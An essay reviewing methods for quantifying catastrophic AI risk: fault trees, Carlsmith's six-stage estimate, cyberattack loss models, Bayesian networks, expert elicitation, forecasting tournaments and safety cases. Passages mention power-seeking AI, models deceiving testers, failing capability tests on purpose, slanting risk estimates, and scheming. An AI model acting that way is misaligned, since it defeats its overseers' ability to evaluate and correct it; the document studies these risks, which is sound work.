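Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, brought these tools to AI safety. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, drew a tree whose top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. It has three gates:

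- Catastrophe (AND): superintelligence is physically possible, somebody builds one, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe.
- Somebody builds one (OR): people create it directly, or they create a "seed" AI that builds a series of ever more intelligent successors.
- Its actions are unsafe (AND): it has goals whose pursuit would cause a catastrophe, and no person, rival AI or anything else deters it.

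"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination.

Barrett and Baum presented the tree as a logic model and explained how an analyst could add numbers. In an example with invented numbers, superintelligence is possible with probability 0.9. If it is possible, people build it directly with probability 0.2 and through a seed AI with probability 0.3, so the probability that somebody builds it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The chance of a decisive advantage is 0.5, of dangerous goals 0.5, and of nothing deterring it 0.8. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 7.9%. Halving the chance of dangerous goals halves this total, but halving the chance of the seed route lowers it only to 5.8%, because people can still build superintelligence directly.

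Barrett and Baum also described the risk as a race, since people must develop safety measures before superintelligence. An event tree can represent the timing, with a branch and a probability for each year in which a breakthrough might occur. They proposed that AI specialists decide which steps belong in the model and that specialists in technological forecasting estimate how long those steps take. Where possible, the model should include intermediate steps that analysts could check against actual events.

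Yampolskiy and Armstrong helped edit the book that published the chapter, and the book also reprinted Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, so AI safety researchers hardly excluded the idea. But no company or government is known to have filled in the tree. Barrett and Baum had warned that large parts of any such model would lack empirical data. The tree also leaves out, by design, some disasters that require neither a superintelligence nor world domination, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. Later risk models concentrate on cases like that.

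### Mapping the debate

The next large attempt came from within the field. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extended a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about advanced AI. The project's map covers paths to human-level machine intelligence, how suddenly capabilities might grow, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control. The project's members built the map in software that could take probabilities. They published it in instalments on LessWrong and, according to *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, hoped that readers' criticism would serve as a form of expert consultation.

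Aryeh Englander and colleagues then built a smaller, quantitative model under the same project. They used Analytica, the influence-diagram software from Max Henrion's company, and based the model's structure on a report that many people in AI safety had already read.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The report concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position. Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it.

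| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People are able to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

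In fault-tree terms, this is a single AND gate with six inputs. The result is a product, so doubling any factor doubles it, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Third factor 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% |
| First five factors each ten points lower | 1.8% |
| First five factors each ten points higher | 12.0% |
| Same average factors, but two kinds of world | 11.0% |

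The last row shows the effect of correlation. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. The third, fourth and fifth factors are 70%, 90% and 70% if it is hard, and 10%, 40% and 10% if it is easy. They average to Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%, and the product of those averages is 0.104. But the product of the three factors is 0.441 in the hard case and 0.004 in the easy one, which averages to about 0.22.

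Carlsmith's instruction to estimate each stage given the earlier ones would correct this if people followed it fully. On these invented figures, someone who assumes that safe systems are hard to build should put the next two stages at 84% and 66%. Someone who doesn't carry that assumption forward will probably say something nearer 65% and 40%. There are good reasons to expect the stages to be linked. Carlsmith notes that a system able to deceive its testers can look both useful and safe, which affects whether anyone deploys it and whether anyone can correct it later.

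A year after writing the report, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, as *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk* records.

### Reviewers who resisted the decomposition

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%, more than three million times as high. Several reviewers did not accept the six stages as the right way to divide the question.

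Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. Soares merged the later stages into one and gave it 95%. Soares objected partly because the list makes catastrophe seem to need many things to happen, whereas Soares thinks survival needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint and added that the stages leave out some routes to disaster. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's six factors multiply to about 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%.

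These objections are valid against a list of stages joined by "and". They are less damaging to fault trees in general, because an analyst can add an OR gate for each additional route to the disaster. The analyst still needs a view about how the disaster would happen to choose the gates, and the reviewers disagreed about that as much as they did about the numbers.

Englander and colleagues put the reviewers' figures into their model and left blanks where reviewers had resisted the decomposition. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that the reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15%. A curve fitted to the spread of opinion implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. Users can enter their own estimates, weight each expert, and add general considerations, such as how other species have fared beside a more intelligent one.

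The model's builders wanted to show the two sides which assumptions divided them. They did not want anyone to base expected-utility calculations on an average of these opinions. Their precedent was a dispute over disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. The comparison is encouraging but loose, since those organizations could at least inspect the platforms. No developer or regulator is known to have based a decision on either the MTAIR map or the Analytica model.

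### Risk bands in place of precise probabilities

While this work dealt with catastrophe in general, other researchers looked for methods that a company could apply to a particular system. In 2023 Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries for companies trying to build AGI. One was bow-tie analysis, which places an undesired event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Companies still had to work out how to apply the techniques to a language model.

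Wisakanto and colleagues went further and rebuilt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by listing its generators, lines and breakers, finding how often each fails, and combining the rates. A neural network has no such list of parts, and its behaviour may change with further training or a new tool. Their method starts instead with broad aspects of a system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its setting allows it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace how these aspects could lead to harm, and also work backward from possible harms to the aspects that would make them possible.

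They then place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. One formula they suggest is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands typically each span a factor of ten, which avoids false precision but leaves wide uncertainty. If an assessor knows only that each of the three factors lies between 1% and 10%, the product could be anything from one in a million to one in 1,000. With a range that wide, the assessor may be able to rank two hazards but often can't tell whether a system meets a limit.

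Wisakanto and colleagues kept the structure of PRA but used less precise numbers, as one would expect if missing data were the main obstacle to adoption.

### A legal duty without a method

Demand for such methods grew when the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in 2025. Its Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term.

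The most likely reason is that nuclear regulators had a worked example before they made PRA routine, while European officials needed rules for AI when researchers were still drafting candidate methods. Naming one of those methods would have given legal force to an untested approach. Scientists had also been asking for this kind of modeling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) cites a 2023 call by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for detailed, quantified scenarios of how advanced AI could go wrong.

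The open wording allows methods to improve without a change in the text. It also lets a company argue that a written scenario with no numbers is the state of the art, and there is no agreed standard for refuting that.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has produced the most detailed quantified models so far. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work there, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers cannot yet give such guarantees for current AI, because its internal workings come from training rather than piece-by-piece design.

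Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the probabilistic half in six steps. The analyst chooses representative scenarios, breaks each into measurable factors, and estimates the risk without AI. The next steps are to pick indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how a given score would change each factor, and combine the results. For a cyberattack the formula is

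annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million (these figures are also invented). The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of criminals, the attempts each one makes and the damage per success by a fifth, and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to about $26 million. No single change looks alarming, but together they multiply the loss by 2.6, which a test of only one capability would miss.

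Nobody knows the factors exactly, so the estimators give a range for each. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from every range, calculates the loss, and repeats the process many times. The resulting distribution of possible losses can support a claim such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion a year".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts supplied them for all nine. The AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine, and an AI able to complete every task in the two benchmarks raised them further. No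 single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios.

Some results probably reflect the method more than the world. In the espionage scenario, current AI appeared to lower the risk. One cause was that the language models gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the no-AI baseline. For quantities such as damage, the average comes from the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

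With a most likely value of 1 and a range from 0 to 14, the mean is 3. Narrowing the range to between 0.5 and 1.5 lowers the mean to 1, even though the most likely value is unchanged.

The language models' explanations also included the claim that AI tools would hinder the most skilled attackers more than help them. But in November 2025, Anthropic reported a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work. This counts against the models' reason for expecting total losses to fall, though one campaign does not show that they rose.

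Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The estimates could be too high because the models leave out improvements in defence, or too low because they handle rare, very large losses poorly. Publishing figures still lets critics say which input they dispute, and the method shows where further testing would reduce uncertainty most. Murray and colleagues describe this as seeking the greatest value of information, a concept Howard introduced to help people decide what to find out.

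The project has involved specialists from Cisco, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. Company practice has changed less, and frontier safety frameworks still mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do, without estimating how much harm would follow.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues for replacing those capability triggers with measured risk, because phrases such as "meaningful uplift" leave room for argument over whether a model has crossed the threshold. It proposes using a Bayesian network, also called a belief network, which is an influence diagram with only chance nodes.

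A network can include the common causes that a simple product leaves out. In the example with two kinds of world, the analyst would add a node for whether AI is hard to control and draw arrows from it to the third, fourth and fifth stages. The analyst can also update the network with new evidence. Suppose a test result would occur 80% of the time in the hard world and 20% of the time in the easy one. After seeing it, the analyst raises the probability of the hard world from 50% to 80%, and the estimated risk of catastrophe rises from 11% to about 17%.

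The white paper prefers Bayesian networks to fault trees because fault trees are awkward to update as AI changes, and to plain Monte Carlo simulation because that usually needs historical data. Researchers have already used such networks with little data to study ship collisions, ecological damage and chains of accidents at chemical plants. SaferAI's approach overlaps with the white paper's, since Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, with fault-tree fragments inside it.

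Bayesian networks become harder to build as they grow. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they do not directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues present their approach as a path for further research and illustrate it with phishing. They do not set a threshold for intolerable risk, which they consider a matter for society, not statistics.

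### Failures missing from the list

All these methods face the objection that PRA works only if analysts can list the ways a system may fail. Wisakanto and colleagues state it by comparing AI to a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". A capable AI might cause a disaster in a way that nobody had included in the fault tree.

A systematic search through a system's aspects deals with unforeseen failures better than probability bands do, because bands can be assigned only to failures that someone has thought of. The search makes omissions less likely, but it cannot show that none remain, and Murray and colleagues worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios.

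SaferAI responds by modelling a few representative scenarios well and claiming no more than that. The resulting estimate can show that a system is too risky, but not that it is safe enough. If the modelled scenarios alone carry a 3% annual chance of disaster and the limit is 1%, a company has reason to hold the system back. If they add up to 0.2%, the scenarios left out could still take the total over the limit. Participants at the 2026 workshop likewise described many current methods as lower bounds on risk, suited to comparing remedies but not to certifying safety.

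A further reply is that modelling can help even before anyone trusts the totals. Drawing the steps can reveal a bottleneck, a missing test or a hidden disagreement. Two models may also differ widely on expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first. I expect these benefits to survive most of the objection, though agreement between models means less if both leave out the same thing.

The objection is also stronger for some risks than for others. Defenders have catalogued the steps of human cyberattacks for years, but Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK exists for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Loss of control also has no historical cases to learn from, and it is the risk for which a system's inventiveness matters most.

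### Where the work stood in September 2026

The workshop's 22 experts did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk. Most existing models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Modelling the links between inputs is laborious, since five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Many participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile while the data remained so poor, and support was growing for running several simple models and comparing them, as climate scientists do.

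*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes frontier AI risk modelling as nascent compared with that in other safety-critical industries. Incident databases seldom record whether an attacker used AI. Better records would help, but as more attackers adopt AI, analysts lose the AI-free baseline they need to measure its effect.

Analysts can't check a whole catastrophe model against past catastrophes, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. For example, novices in a controlled trial attempt a hacking task with or without AI, and analysts compare the difference in their results with the model's estimate for that step.

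Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge those models. They also wanted a rule barring any organization from auditing a developer it advises. A developer that reveals a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy may expose itself to lawsuits, so participants also proposed legal protection for companies that report such scenarios in good faith.

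## Structured expert judgment

Most probabilities in AI risk models come from people's judgment because there are few records from which to calculate them. Nuclear engineers had the same problem fifty years ago. According to *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize expert judgment in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. The nuclear industry then developed expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts.

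The analyst first identifies the unknown quantities that could change the decision, then writes a precise question about each and tests the questions on a few people. The experts then receive training, since many have never had to express their uncertainty as a probability. They answer privately so that nobody just follows a senior colleague. In many versions, they then read or discuss one another's reasons and answer again. Finally, the analyst combines the answers and documents how each was obtained.

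### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In repeated rounds, experts give estimates and reasons, the organizers circulate both without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. Anonymity reduces the influence of status, and a second round clears up disagreements that came only from misreading a question. But Delphi does not test whether the experts are good at estimating.

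Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed such a test with two colleagues in 1988. In his "classical model", experts answer calibration questions along with the questions of interest. The calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

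The analyst then counts the misses. If an expert's ranges are sound, the probability of m or more misses in n questions is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n − k), for k from m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. With ten questions, we would expect one miss. Three or more would happen to a sound expert 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. Cooke uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score, though the full version also checks how the true values fall around the medians.

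An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so a separate information score rewards narrow ones. The weight is proportional to

accuracy × information

and is zero if accuracy falls below a cutoff. Suppose expert A scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, B scores 0.05 and 2, and C scores 0.002 and 3. With a cutoff of 0.01, C gets no weight, A gets 83% and B gets 17%. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a study, while accuracy scores differ by factors of hundreds or more, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by sounding precise.

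### Whether the weights help

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had earlier asked how the method would do on questions not used to set the weights. In a preliminary check of 14 older studies, performance weights did better in 9, which could easily be luck.

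Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the performance-weighted combinations about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones on the test questions, but their accuracy score was only about 75% as high. Someone who mainly fears being surprised by an extreme outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights.

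The advantage is clearer for single best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of a performance-weighted combination improved predictions by 58% over a plain average of the experts' medians, while the median of an equal-weight combination improved them by 29%. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### Pooling three estimates

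The rule for combining estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 18.4%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 3.6%. The second method converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
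|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 5% | 7.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate and barely changes when the lowest estimate falls a hundredfold. It is the right answer if one of the experts is correct and each is equally likely to be. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling estimates before new evidence arrives gives the same result as pooling them afterwards, but one estimate near zero can pull the mean down almost without limit. For the two most extreme reviewers of Carlsmith's report, at 0.00002% and 77%, the arithmetic mean is about 38% and the geometric mean of odds about 0.08%.

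Cooke's model combines the experts' estimates using a weighted arithmetic mean. If A in the earlier example said 5%, B 50% and C 0.1%, the combined estimate would be 12.5%. If A and B swapped answers, it would be 42.5%.

### Personal probabilities and surveys

People in AI safety often state a personal probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", without defining doom or giving a time frame. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes such numbers as best guesses, made because empirical evidence is lacking.

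*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This is good evidence that the worry is common among researchers, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because respondents answered once, did not see one another's reasons, and all answers counted equally, regardless of how well each respondent predicts.

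An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), came close to Cooke's idea. It pointed out that respondents expected many of its milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show which of them were reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on questions that resolve in six to 24 months, partly to decide how much weight to give longer-range forecasts. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and professional forecasters both underestimated progress, but by the second year only the researchers had improved.

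### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the most elaborate exercise, which lasted from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 specialists in AI and other possible sources of catastrophe, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, revising their forecasts as they went. They could earn money for persuasive arguments and for predicting what others would say.

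The medians below come mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

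Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because their forecasts about 2100 could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only over the long range.

Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat. Readers of the announcement also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some participants complained of hasty answers and slow written exchanges, so better discussion might have produced more agreement.

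The wording of a question can matter even more. When a related survey of the public asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of rare events, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities. Even so, an effect that large is a strong reason to train respondents and test questions first.

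By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts were more accurate on AI, but this finding rests on four closely related results. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and typical individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

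Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so weighting participants by their short-range scores would have changed the long-range averages very little. Weighting them only by their scores on the AI questions might have raised the estimates, but four results are too few to justify that.

The institute now surveys a standing panel. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, which distinguishes disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The superforecasters' median probability of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%.

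### The MIT Delphi study

The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran a large Delphi study of AI risks in late 2025, published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three monthly rounds. There were 24 risks, but experts rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical, cost-effective precautions. In later rounds they saw the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

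The panel's average probability of catastrophe under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% with precautions. The average for every risk was still above 5% with precautions.

"Catastrophe" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. These are very different events, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different ones in mind. The threshold is also far below the 2022 tournament's, which explains much of the difference between the two sets of estimates.

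That may not explain the whole difference between the panels' estimates. The institute's 2026 panel gave about a one-in-four chance that the smaller disaster, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% and 70% above gives very roughly a 15% to 18% chance by 2031 of an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a single category of harm that was much deadlier or comparably costly. This could be because it included intangible harms. Self-selection could also have contributed, since some experts nominated themselves and all rated their own specialties.

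The published method describes no calibration questions, and the probabilities are simple averages. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, and that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for deciding whether a given risk exceeds a limit.

### Language models as stand-in experts

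Jackson and colleagues explain that simulated experts like those in SaferAI's cyberattack models are appealing because people who understand both current AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce, and interviewing them is slow. The simulated experts' estimates were coherent and moved in plausible directions, but nobody has shown that they are accurate. Other studies found that such estimates vary from one language model to another and are skewed towards situations common in the training data. Comparing them with human estimates is only a partial test, because groups of human experts disagree too.

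Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular. A more capable system might recognize why it is being asked and slant its answer.

Cooke's test would suit simulated experts, since a language model can answer hundreds of calibration questions cheaply. The test detects overly narrow ranges like those in SaferAI's espionage scenario. The questions would have to be about events after the model's training, or the model might remember the answers.

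### Calibration for an unprecedented event

A limited web search found no study that applies Cooke's performance weights to advanced AI, although Barrett and Baum named the method in 2017 as an option for their fault tree. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds that research on other existential risks has also used structured methods only occasionally. The nearest application may be a 2012 paper on information security cited in Cooke (2022), *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. The work of writing good calibration questions for each field is a likelier obstacle than gatekeeping. AI forecasters could also turn to superforecasters, whom organizers select by track record. But those records mostly concern current events, while Cooke's questions come from the field under study.

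A more basic objection is that no calibration question resembles a question about an event that has never happened. Defenders of Cooke's method can reply that the quantities experts are asked to estimate can seldom be observed in other fields either, which is why analysts test the weights on held-out calibration questions. Those tests show that skill carries over between similar questions, but not that it carries over to questions about human extinction, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think it does.

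Colson and Cooke limit the method to subjects for which relevant expertise and related measurements exist. A new chemical's toxicity in humans qualifies, because researchers can measure its toxicity in animals. They add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as an AI catastrophe probably would.

Small probabilities are hard to test. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance this year and another gives each 0.1%. If none happens, the evidence favours the second expert by only about 2.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 such questions, but the 33 studies used between 7 and 17 calibration questions each.

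The objection is weaker for the separate steps of a risk model, where the results of trials with novice hackers, for example, could serve as answers to calibration questions. Barrett and Baum warn that a pooled number hides disagreement when experts start from different basic assumptions, and this seems right for the overall chance of catastrophe. A figure halfway between the tournament's 3% and 0.38% would represent neither group's view.

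## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators use safety cases to support the decision whether a system may run, which a probability from a risk model or a panel of experts does not settle on its own. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the nuclear industry to 1965. The rail, aviation, defence, car and medical device industries later adopted them.

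### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the parts of a safety case in a 2026 guide for its inspectors, *Safety cases*. A claim is an assertion that the operator must show to be true, for example that the fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of the facts behind the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim and states the assumptions. Claims can be nested, so a claim about the whole plant can rest on claims about the fuel, the cooling and the staff.

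Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The two main notations are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Both build on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who analysed everyday arguments in the 1950s. Toulmin's scheme includes rebuttals, circumstances in which the claim would fail.

The diagram comes late in the work, because the operator must first list the possible faults, estimate their likelihood and consequences, and reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. At the design stage, the case is mostly a statement of intentions, and the operator adds evidence as construction proceeds. ONR wants an adequate case before each new stage begins, because completed construction is hard to change. The operator then updates the case whenever the plant changes, and normally reviews all of it every ten years until the plant is dismantled.

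The operator owns the safety case and is its main user. Every day, staff follow operating limits, maintenance schedules and training requirements that come from the case. The case should also list its own weak spots and be clear enough for independent reviewers to challenge.

### A case for a model that cannot help a hacker

Suppose a company believes its new model is too weak to help an amateur attack a hospital. A very short (and invented) safety case might look like this:

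| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next six months, the model will not enable an amateur to break into a hospital's computers through an undiscovered software flaw |
| Argument | Somebody has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, and neither the amateur nor the model can |
| Claim 1 | Amateurs cannot do this alone |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Records of past attacks, and a trial in which every amateur failed |
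| Claim 2 | The model cannot do it for them, whatever tools they add |
| Evidence for claim 2 | The model solved none of 200 test tasks |

The weakest step is from the 200 failures to claim 2. Even if the tasks are a fair sample of real flaws, the result rules out only success rates above about 1.5%, with the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an amateur who used the model on 100 programs would have a 78% chance of breaking at least one. The tasks may also not be a fair sample, attackers might find better prompts or tools than the testers did, and the model might have failed on purpose.

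The case also doesn't cover stolen passwords or deceptive emails. The company chose its claim before listing the hazards, and an attack outside that claim could harm a hospital just as much.

### How AI companies came to promise safety cases

AI safety researchers took up the idea quickly and credited its source. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify their decisions, and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) followed in October 2024. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote it, had reviewed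 risk assessment techniques from other industries the year before.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers helped write a template for a "cyber inability" argument, the kind in the example above. They also helped sketch a control case for a company that uses a model internally without trusting it. The evidence for that case comes from one team trying to get the model to leak sensitive data while another tries to stop it.

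The institute also invited criticism. At its conference in Berkeley in November 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby, two engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, presented *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They called themselves outsiders and said that the company and national frameworks they had examined offered only weak forms of assurance. The institute's decision to let them speak suggests that the field was not excluding outside critics.

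Anthropic and Google DeepMind both promised in their frontier safety frameworks to produce safety cases once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. These promises are loosely worded. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argued in early 2025 that no company had clearly committed to showing that the risk was very low, or had set up any way to enforce such a commitment.

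As of late 2026, the closest thing to a full published safety case is Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. No developer is known to have published a case that covers all the severe risks of a frontier model. Anthropic has published sketches of parts of a case and, more recently, risk reports, some of which the evaluation nonprofit METR has reviewed. In a risk report, the developer estimates how large a risk is and explains why, but need not conclude that the system is safe enough.

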